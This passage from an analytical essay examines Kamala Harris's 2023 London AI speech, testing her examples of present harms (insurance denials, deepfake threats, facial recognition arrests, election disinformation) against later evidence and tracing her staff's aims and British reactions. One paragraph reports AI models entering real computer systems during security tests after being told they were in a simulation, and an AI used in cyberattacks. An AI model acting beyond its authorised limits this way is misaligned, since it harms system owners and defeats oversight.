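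High reversal rates are also common across the industry, whether or not an algorithm was involved. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health research organisation KFF, covers requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests. Patients appealed against 11.5% of the denials and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, which makes about 380,000 reversals in the year. For 2025, Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives a denial rate of 12% and a success rate on appeal of 67%, but insurers reported these figures under a new system, so the two years may not be comparable. The figures are good evidence that insurers often refuse care they should pay for, but they do little to show that AI is to blame.

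UnitedHealth's defence has become more specific. In July 2024, according to the judge, it denied any use of nH Predict. By 2026 it was arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the tool did not decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

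In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. He allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can win by showing that software made them instead, without proving that the software was faulty. In March 2026 a magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, development and use, but not its source code, data or rules (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The case may therefore end without anyone testing in court whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

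The case against UnitedHealth should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Patients have brought a similar case against Humana, another large insurer, over the same tool. The *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) in that case lists four surviving claims, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in early 2026.

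The best evidence from outside the courts comes from Senate investigators. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Blumenthal (2025), the senator who led the inquiry, later wrote to UnitedHealth that his staff had reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents. The staff found that insurers refused admission to some post-acute facilities more often during the years when they were investing heavily in predictive technology. The magistrate judge in Minnesota cited the report for the finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using nH Predict. The timing suggests that the technology contributed to the denials, but a company that had decided to cut spending might have both bought the tool and tightened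 its rules.

By 2026, barriers to post-acute care remained and in some cases had worsened, according to new findings by a federal inspector general cited in *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of care providers. In January 2026, the federal government began testing technology-assisted approval for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states, according to KFF.

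A case in Tennessee more closely matches the words "kicked off". In March 2019 the state introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for TennCare, its version of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. TennCare serves about 1.7 million people. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had caused TennCare to overlook some categories of eligibility. Some disabled people lost their cover as a result. The plaintiffs had alleged that the state's policies caused thousands of people to lose their insurance, and the court ruled for them on most but not all of the issues.

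The state also made the errors hard to correct. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024) describes how TennCare sent people letters that cited a 95-page collection of rules without identifying the rule that applied to them. It refused hearings to people who could not show in advance that they had a valid dispute. It knew the system was misjudging three groups of disabled people but kept ending their coverage for months before fixing it. Grusin and Edwards work for one of the organisations that brought the case, but they quote the judge's criticisms at length. The judge ordered the two sides to discuss remedies.

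Arkansas used software to ration care at home. From 2016 the state assigned disabled people to groups based on their diagnoses and answers to a questionnaire, and each group received a set number of hours of help with tasks such as washing and dressing. Nurses had previously set the hours at their own discretion. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit said the change cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of a state supreme court ruling. In May 2018, when the programme served about 8,800 people, a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

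A replacement system in 2019 caused a different problem. The state removed one disabled person from the programme entirely and cut the care of two others by about 30%, although their health had not improved. All three appealed at once, which should have kept their care in place, but the state made the cuts anyway. For several months they skipped meals and baths, fell while trying to manage alone and missed medical treatment. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that they settled for $460,000 in August 2023, less than three months before Harris spoke. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the new system found 30% of people ineligible.

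The Tennessee and Arkansas systems seem to have applied rules that people had written, rather than patterns a program had learned from data. This makes no difference to someone who has lost their carer, but it does affect what governments should do. The AI Safety Institute that Harris announced would test advanced models, and those tests would not have found a programming error in TennCare's eligibility system. Clear letters and prompt hearings would have helped far more than such tests.

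### Deepfake threats

Estimates of how many people have suffered deepfake sexual abuse vary because researchers ask different questions. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that 2.2% said they had been victims. *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2022) reported 14.1% for Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but it asked about any digitally altered sexual image, including crude edits and threats to share one. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them.

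These surveys give little idea of how often abusive partners make the kind of threat Harris described. The evidence on threats involving intimate images in general is better. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, reported in *The Naked Threat* (2020) that one in 14 adults in England and Wales had received such a threat. Current or former partners made 72% of the threats against women. Refuge did its research before AI image generators were widely available, so most of the pictures were presumably real.

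Abusers are likely to use deepfakes in the same way. A man who threatens his partner with a real nude photograph must first have one, but he can make a deepfake from an ordinary picture of her face. He can therefore blackmail even a woman who has never let anyone photograph her undressed. It is still uncertain how many abusive partners have done this.

The technology became much easier to use after Harris spoke. Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that the site's chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figures are for images rather than victims, and not all of the images were nude or showed a real person. Still, the estimate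 suggests that software for making such pictures had moved from obscure websites to one of the world's largest social networks.

American law now covers Harris's example almost exactly. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so in order to intimidate or coerce the victim. A threat involving a deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months in prison. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule doesn't help a woman whose partner keeps the image on his phone and shows it only to her, so the ban on threats matters more for her. She would still have to report him, which many victims of domestic abuse are afraid to do.

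The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Banning this software could in principle prevent abuse that American law only punishes afterwards, but people can run image generators on their own computers, and it is too early to tell how much difference the ban will make.

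### Wrongful arrest and imprisonment

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had linked a blurred image of the thief to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had then picked him out of a set of six photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Hill (2020) first reported the arrest in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

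Williams was a father whom police wrongly arrested, but they held him for 30 hours, which most people would not call imprisonment. By August 2023, the public knew of six Americans who said that police had wrongly arrested them after a facial recognition match, and all six were Black. Later reports include much longer detentions.

| Person | Place and date of arrest | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
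| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | About 11 hours |
| Robert Williams | Detroit area, January 2020 | About 30 hours |
| Randal Reid | Georgia, November 2022 | Six days |
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Ten days |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025 | More than five months |
| Christopher Gatlin | Missouri, 2021 | More than a year |

Gatlin's case comes closest to what Harris described. He was a 29-year-old father of four when police in the St Louis area arrested him for an assault on a security guard. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a detective built the case on a facial recognition result, despite a warning in local policy against relying on one alone. Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name. Most of this had happened before Harris spoke, but the newspaper only published its investigation in January 2025, so she had probably never heard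 of him.

All six people in the table were in custody while police or prosecutors pursued a case that later collapsed, and none was serving a sentence. Even so, several months in jail before trial can leave someone without a job or home, and Gatlin's family would have seen little difference between that and a prison sentence.

Harris also said that the software was biased. Tests support her in general, though they cannot prove that bias caused a particular arrest. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards agency tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. Rates were often highest for people of African and East Asian descent, and they were higher for women than for men. However, the algorithms varied greatly, and some of the most accurate showed little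 or no difference between groups when searching a large database.

More recent tests in Britain found a large racial gap in false matches by facial recognition software that police were using. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the tool that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. At one of the settings it tested, the tool produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

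Police can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match, but they then get fewer useful leads. When British forces tried a stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Officers complained about the drop, and the forces went back to the looser setting. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing. Britain's experience suggests that police can largely fix bias in facial recognition if someone tests the software and they act on the results.

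Better software would not have prevented all the American arrests, because a search of millions of photographs will often turn up a stranger who looks like the suspect. Avoiding a wrongful arrest then depends on whether the police check the match. The Washington Post found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Detroit changed its rules in June 2024, when it settled with Williams for $300,000. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

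### Disinformation and elections

Harris's claim about democracy was the broadest of the four. People do seem to be bad at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 studies and found that participants judged correctly about 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. But outside a laboratory, people can also consider who published a video, whether other outlets confirm it and whether it fits what they already know.

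The 2024 elections were the first large test, and the flood of deepfakes that many governments and journalists had expected mostly did not arrive. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) identified AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held since the start of 2023 or due in 2024. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) concluded that half of the 78 examples of political AI content it examined were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

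Some attempts to manipulate elections were serious. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary easily. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. This may be the most serious harm to an election involving online manipulation, but the main concern was networks of accounts and undeclared promotion, not fabricated videos.

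AI-made political content became far more common in the United States in 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that spending on these ads for the November midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, and such a small starting figure makes the increase sound more dramatic than it was. Some advertisers used AI only to replace stock footage. Others made deepfakes of their opponents, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

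Advertising spending measures volume rather than influence. Groups linked to the Republican party placed about 90% of the AI-made advertisements, yet the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The advertisements may still have had an effect, since the Republicans might have done even worse without them, but the result makes it hard to argue that whoever makes the most AI content wins.

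Experiments can measure influence more directly, and they give more cause for concern about chatbots than about fake videos. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. However, these volunteers had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and a change in attitude during a study may not change anyone's vote.

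AI can also make people doubt things that are true. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally was an AI fake, although thousands of people had attended. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. So people still generally believed video when the experiments were run. Harris was right that AI was adding to disinformation, but there is little evidence so far that it has left the public unable to tell what is true.

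### The threats Harris set against current harms

Harris contrasted these four harms with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she presented as dangers still to come. By 2026, such cyberattacks were already happening. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with AI doing most of the work, and had broken into a few of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which its models entered real computer systems during security tests after being told that they were in a simulation. All these intrusions were far from the unprecedented scale that Harris warned about. Biological weapons remain a more distant threat. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice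 Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they could complete a core set of laboratory tasks, but this result may not hold for trained biologists or for models newer than those of mid-2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as capable enough to require its safeguards against helping with known chemical and biological weapons.

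## What Harris and her office said the speech was for

Harris may have talked about present harms in London only because she had worked on them for years, or she may also have meant to respond to the summit's agenda. The most direct evidence is a letter from members of Congress, the material her office sent to reporters, and her own remarks at Bletchley Park the next day.

### The letter from Congress

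On 31 October, the day before the speech, 23 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Harris about the summit. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Sara Jacobs of California led the effort. The Office of Senator Ed Markey (2023) published a copy with the names of three senators and 20 representatives. Jacobs's office gave a slightly lower total in its press release, *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Ed Markey Urge VP Kamala Harris* (2023).

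The legislators called global security risks "an important priority" but said that existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities needed urgent attention too. They asked Harris to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety", with a footnote to Lazar and Nelson's article in Science. They also hoped she would talk about how algorithms affect people's access to housing, credit, jobs and education, and their treatment in the criminal justice system. The word "existential" does not appear in the letter.

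The legislators noted that the summit would concentrate on frontier AI, including threats to biosecurity and the loss of human control, and they wanted rights and democratic values to stay central to the discussion. But they praised the British government for including a roundtable on risks to society, and asked Harris to make their points there. That roundtable took place on 1 November, when she was in London.

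Harris's definition of AI safety closely matched what the legislators had asked for in their letter, and Jacobs and Markey applauded her "adoption" of an inclusive definition in *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023). But the letter is unlikely to have had much influence, because Harris's plane left for London at 9:12 am Washington time on the day of the letter (Green, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of October 31, 2023*, 2023), and by the next morning the British press was quoting from the prepared text. Her staff may have seen a draft of the letter earlier, since congressional offices often share them, but there is no evidence of this.

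The theme also predated the letter. Harris's press secretary announced the trip on 26 October. Allen (2023) wrote in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* that Harris would "continue to advocate" for human, civil, labour and consumer rights, for privacy, for a role for civil society in AI policy and for holding companies accountable. She wrote that the trip was meant to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. Allen did not mention a new definition of AI safety, so this part of the plan became public only on the day of the speech.

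Harris had already linked the two kinds of risk on 4 May, a month before Sunak announced the summit. In her statement after meeting the chief executives, she warned that AI could increase threats to safety and security, infringe civil rights and privacy, and erode faith in democracy. By July she was raising most of the subjects of her four London examples. Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, noted that she talked about racial bias and misinformation at her meeting with civil rights, labour and consumer leaders. The guests included the head of AARP and Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse of intimate images. Harris therefore did not need Sunak's agenda or the letter to prompt her to talk about older people, abused women or biased software. In London she added the claim that such harms could be existential.

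### The excerpts

Harris's office gave reporters excerpts of the speech several hours before she delivered it. Hughes (2023), in *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk*, was already quoting them in the Independent at 9:22 am. The office sent excerpts again at 1:11 pm to Bilbassy-Charters, that day's pool reporter, who travelled with Harris and shared her notes with the rest of the press. Harris started speaking about half an hour later.

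The longest of the four excerpts contained the passage on cyberattacks and biological weapons, the claim that other threats "also feel existential" and the definition of AI safety. The others covered leaders' duty to protect the public, the administration's vision for AI, and regulation of companies. The office left out the four questions about the older man, the threatened woman, the young father and democracy, perhaps to save space or to keep them fresh for the audience. Journalists who wrote their stories that morning therefore had the milder claim about how people feel, but not the questions in which Harris went further.

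Harris kept closely to the prepared text, and the most interesting change was to her definition of AI safety. The excerpt read "to define AI safety we must consider and address" the full spectrum of risk. At the embassy she inserted the words "I offer that", which made the definition sound more like a proposal. In its press release after the speech, her office dropped that qualification and stated that she had "defined AI safety".

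Harris had already used parts of the speech at the White House on 30 October, when Biden signed his executive order. In *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*, she speaks of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from AI's potential harm, and of bringing leaders together before generative AI "captured global attention". Both passages are almost identical to ones near the start of the London speech. At least this much of the speech was standard administration language that she would probably have used whatever Sunak had put on his agenda.

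### The background briefing

At 1:16 pm, 27 minutes before the speech, Harris's office sent Bilbassy-Charters a long note explaining it. Reporters could attribute the note only to "a White House official". The note is the most detailed surviving statement of what her staff wanted the speech to achieve.

The official listed three goals:

- to define AI safety and urge other countries to address the full spectrum of risk, from potentially catastrophic risks to harms already happening, such as bias and misinformation
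- to present the administration's vision of AI in the public interest
- to set out what the United States had done and would do, as "a model for global action"

Harris spent little of the speech on the definition and the argument for it, but her office put the definition first. That placement is better evidence of the definition's importance to her staff than its length in the speech.

In the note, the official said Harris was "using her time in the United Kingdom" to argue that governments also had to address harms other than catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. She wanted to correct the view, held by "many voices" in the debate, that governments and companies should have "an overriding focus" on those threats. The United States agreed that they were profound risks that required global action, but Harris believed governments "can and must address both".

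This note is the strongest documentary evidence that Harris chose the occasion deliberately. Her staff knew that the world's attention would be on AI safety that week, and they wanted her to use it to argue against too narrow a focus. They could have written the note because they thought Sunak's agenda was mistaken, because they saw a good opportunity to reach an international audience, or both.

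The official did not say who the "many voices" were. The British government, which hosted the summit, is an obvious candidate given its agenda, but it had acknowledged other harms, as had the Center for AI Safety. Few of the best-known participants in the debate had publicly said that catastrophic threats should override everything else, so the note somewhat exaggerates the position Harris was opposing. Like the speech, the note leaves out loss of control.

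The note differs from the speech in several other ways.

| Subject | Briefing | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | "Many voices" want an "overriding focus" on catastrophe | Harris did not mention them |
| Present harms | They "can feel existential to individuals" | They "feel existential", followed by four questions implying that they are |
| "Existential to whom?" | Harris "has often asked" this | She did not use these words |
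| Power over AI | AI must serve the people and not "tech companies or authoritarian governments" | She criticised some technology companies but did not mention authoritarian governments |
| American leadership | Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" | She called American policies "a model for global policy" but did not claim leadership outright |

Harris's staff used the word "existential" more carefully than she did. They described catastrophic risks as existential to humanity and said only that present harms can feel existential to individuals.

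The note also lists questions about AI that Harris did not ask in London: whose biases programmers write into the code, whose interests AI serves, who profits from adopting it quickly and who suffers most. The official connected these with earlier technological change, which had often left behind workers, women, communities of colour and people outside the richest countries. These questions give a clearer reason for the wide definition than Harris's rhetorical questions do, because governments that define AI safety only by total damage may not notice that the same groups keep suffering it.

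The sentence on leadership suggests a different motive. The official said the United States could "catalyze global action in a way that only the United States can", and that Harris would make clear that it would continue to lead. Hughes contrasted this with Sunak's wish for Britain to play a major international role in regulating AI. Harris might have wanted to assert American leadership even if the summit had fully covered bias and deepfakes, since governments can compete for leadership while agreeing about risk.

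However, American officials often talk about leadership, and Allen had used the phrase on 26 October. The White House also planned to share information and research with Britain's new AI Safety Institute. The word "re-assert" suggests that somebody on Harris's staff thought other countries had begun to doubt America's position, but it doesn't show that that person saw Britain as an adversary.

Officials write background briefings to influence the next day's stories. The briefings are therefore good evidence of the message a government has prepared, but much weaker evidence of what a politician privately wants, especially in relations with an ally. If Harris's aides had hoped to embarrass Sunak, they would hardly have said so in a note to travelling reporters on the day he was to receive her at Downing Street, so the absence of any criticism of the summit proves little.

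The office's press release after the speech is slightly more revealing, because its staff could choose which coverage to promote. It listed four headlines. The Associated Press headline set the summit's work on cutting-edge AI beside Harris's call for more to be done immediately, and the New York Times headline led with existential harm that was already here. The Washington Post and The Hill headlines were about her plans and made no such contrast. Her staff were evidently comfortable with a story in which she asked for more than the summit was doing, though they may just have wanted to show that major newspapers had covered her.

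Sunak showed no sign of offence in public. When he welcomed Harris that evening, he called her a leader on the subject and told her that her speech had been "incredibly significant" (Harris and Sunak 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). He was speaking to a visiting vice president in front of cameras, so he would probably have been polite in any case.

### At Bletchley Park

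Harris's staff prepared a similar message for the summit. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, passed on a background note about the two sessions Harris was to attend on the second day.

The first was for political leaders. Harris would tell them they had to manage the full spectrum of risks, which the official now described as "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". Her list in London had begun with threats to humanity as a whole, which this one left out. Perhaps her staff assumed the other leaders needed no reminder. Harris would also ask them to coordinate on tools to tell authentic government material from AI-made content, limits on the use of discriminatory algorithms by lenders, landlords and medical professionals, and the creation of bodies like the new US AI Safety Institute.

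In the second session, company executives and representatives of civil society joined the leaders. Harris told the companies to put the wellbeing of customers, the security of communities and the stability of democracies ahead of profit. She also said that no conversation about the future of AI should sideline workers, civil rights advocates, researchers or the communities affected. She had said much of this at the embassy, but now she was addressing the people she was criticising, with Sunak as host.

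Harris may not have said all this. Reporters saw only the opening of the first session, where she listened as Sunak praised American initiatives on AI, and they could not attend the second. The note is therefore evidence only of a plan to raise present harms at a meeting whose agenda had largely excluded them.

Harris was more forceful that afternoon, when she told reporters that part of the American role in the meetings had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*). She would hardly have said "require" if she thought everyone already agreed. This is probably the best evidence in her own words that she saw the wider definition as something the other participants needed to hear, and not just as a description of American policy.

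She also came closer to stating the premise behind her argument, which her London audience had to infer from the four questions. She said that people should define existential threats by "who they may harm" as well as by what they are, so the definition may differ depending on who is involved.

But Harris praised the summit. She thanked Sunak for his friendship and said he had "shown great leadership in bringing us all together". She was particularly pleased that he had invited civil society as well as governments and companies. A reporter asked her on the way in whether the summit would make a difference, and Green recorded her answer: "I do. I do. We're working together." She told reporters afterwards that she and Sunak had discussed cooperation between their two AI safety institutes. These remarks count against the idea that she wanted the summit to fail, though they don't rule out a disagreement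 over the agenda, since leaders can praise a meeting while trying to widen it.

Harris was less clear about whether she had persuaded anyone. A reporter asked if the other leaders now understood the importance of the full spectrum of risks and were leaning towards it. Harris answered that the United States' voice had been "significant", then talked about giving civil society an equal voice, where she thought her side had had "a great impact". Green told other reporters that Harris believed the message had been well received. That is a reasonable reading of her tone, but Harris did not say that any leader had changed their mind.

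She was more specific about disinformation, the last of her four examples, which she said was one of the biggest concerns of most of the leaders she had spoken to. If so, they needed little persuading about it. She traced her own concern to her time on the Senate Intelligence Committee several years before the summit, when it was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election.

### "Existential to whom?"

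The question that best sums up Harris's argument is not in the London speech. It seems to have first appeared publicly in the briefing of 1 November, where the official wrote that she had "often asked" it when speaking about AI. She may well have done so in private meetings. Gaynor's notes on her July meeting do not include the word "existential", but they give only highlights of what she said.

Others had made the same point before Harris, including Whittaker in her reply to Hinton that spring. No document shows whether Harris or her staff read Whittaker's comments, heard the argument from campaigners or thought of it themselves.

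Harris used the question again on 29 November, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed her at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference, and asked how she would regulate AI. The transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President in a Moderated Conversation* (Harris, 2023), shows that she recalled her visit to London and asked "existential to whom?", or a close variant, five times. She again described the father whom police jailed after a facial recognition error, but replaced the older man who lost his health plan with an older person whom a fraudster cheated with an imitation of a grandson's voice.

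She also said more about catastrophe than she had in London. She brought up the film *The Terminator* and "machine versus man", a popular version of loss of control. She said many people would argue that this was a possibility to take seriously, but it was "not a current threat". In the same answer, she said that existential risks from AI were real. Her priorities may have been clearer at the conference than in the speech. She placed the danger of uncontrolled AI in the future without dismissing it, and she wanted policy to deal with current threats as well.

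The briefing shows that Harris's staff knew the narrower meaning researchers give "existential" and were contrasting it with hers. Harris herself may not have meant to challenge the research literature by applying the word to a fraud victim or a prisoner's family, since her language that day suggests that she used it more loosely than researchers do. She also called climate change an "existential crisis" and said that doubts about whether NATO still had a reason to exist had been an "existential question".

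Apart from what aides told Politico and Bloomberg at the time, Harris's staff seem to have published little about why she gave the speech. Her technology policy adviser, Ami Fields-Meyer, led work on the parts of the executive order that protect vulnerable people, secured the $200 million from foundations that she announced in London, and helped to negotiate the first international agreement on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' short biography, *Ami Fields-Meyer*. So at least one of her advisers had worked on both present harms and international diplomacy, but the biography doesn't mention who wrote the speech or what they thought of Sunak's agenda.

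## What reporters and British officials made of the timing

Many of the reporters who covered the speech also wrote about its timing. Harris spoke on the summit's opening day, about 50 miles from Bletchley Park, and mentioned Sunak's event only briefly. Some reporters thought she was correcting his agenda, while others thought the US government was reminding everyone that it led the field. The reporters relied heavily on unnamed officials, whose job was to make their own government look good.

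### The press accounts and their sources

The sharpest account, by Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt in Politico, began "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". They called her appeal to address the full spectrum of risks a "gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential dangers that had not yet materialised. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, included the article in *FLASHBACK* (2024), a press release praising Harris during her run for president.

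The words "gentle rebuke" are the reporters' own. Harris's aides made a narrower claim, that she had included the passage on present harms intentionally. One US official said that the two countries were close allies who agreed about a lot, but that there were "certain issues" on which the whole world should work together. No official in the article criticised the summit's agenda. Daniels and Manancourt also quoted an audience member, an American marketing executive living in Britain, who liked how Harris related AI to people's daily lives. They presented her remark as a sign that listeners had noticed the difference between the two governments, but the executive did not mention Britain.

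The aides were blunter about American influence, telling Politico that one of Harris's goals was to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one said. They also said she disliked arriving on foreign trips "empty handed" and had pressed colleagues for a timetable so that Biden's executive order would be ready before she travelled. So the order's release two days before her speech was at least partly planned.

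Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Harris spoke away from the conference "to allow for more press attention", but gave no source. The explanation is plausible, because the main discussions at Bletchley took place behind closed doors, while at the embassy she had a live broadcast, a large audience and a stage to herself. She was not due at the summit until the next day in any case. Bloomberg added that her team was pleased with the attention the speech got.

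In the most serious complaint, two sources told Reuters that some people might have to leave Bletchley early because Harris had invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that Wednesday. Some British executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. Reuters named only one of them, Sachin Dev Duggal, who said, "It's a huge issue, and it undermines the core focus here." RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, identified his company as Builder.ai in its version of the story.

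It is unclear what this event was. Bilbassy-Charters, the pool reporter, noted that Harris finished speaking at 1:59 pm and then met embassy staff in private. Her notes do not mention a meeting with researchers, though reporters might not have known about one. The sources may have meant the speech itself, since its audience included people from universities and civil society. Either way, anyone who attended both events would have missed a good part of the summit's first day. Reuters did not say how many people did.

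Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, was the most critical of the outside observers. He told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit", and called the timing of its announcements "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was leading. Menon was judging the announcements' effect on Sunak and did not claim to know what Harris intended.

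Other commentators thought Biden had done more than Harris to draw attention away from the summit. In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Nover wrote that Biden's executive order had competed with the summit for attention, and mentioned Harris only as one of the summit's eminent guests. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill likewise counted her attendance among the prime minister's successes.

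### The British replies

British officials denied in public that they minded the timing. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* reported that Downing Street called her visit "great", and quoted a source there who was pleased to have "such a strong cast list". Sunak told Politico's podcast that the Americans had done the opposite of stealing his thunder by choosing the moment of his summit for an important speech and an executive order. TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) quoted the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, making a similar point: "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

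These statements are weak evidence of what British officials felt, because Sunak would have made the damage worse by admitting that a guest had upstaged him, and he wanted American cooperation on testing AI models. A source in Britain's technology department was a little more candid, telling Reuters that the American "policy blitz" was "not necessarily a bad thing", then adding, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." The complaint is mild, but it suggests that the reported invitations had caused some irritation.

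A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had informed Britain months earlier that it planned to open its own AI Safety Institute, and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said separately that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the announcements. If this is right, it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that Harris ambushed Sunak.

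The official's account also casts doubt on Stickings (2023), *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, which described the American institute as "imitating" the one Sunak had announced a week before and billed as a world first. Washington had described its plan to London months earlier, so it can hardly have copied Sunak's in a week. Sunak may well have known, when he claimed to be first, that the Americans were about to follow. The official's account covers only the institute, however, and does not show that anyone in London knew Harris would redefine AI safety.

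Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, was the only British official in these accounts to answer her argument. "I think the short-term risks, long-term risks distinction is overblown," he told reporters at Bletchley. He said companies were already training models, some 50 times more powerful than existing ones, so the risks from frontier AI were near-term too.

Clifford had a point about how soon such dangers might arrive, as the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 showed. But Harris had distinguished between harms already happening and harms that had not happened yet, and a danger a year away is still in the second group. Clifford also did not explain why a summit on AI safety should spend less time on a wrongful arrest than on a future model.

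### What the summit covered

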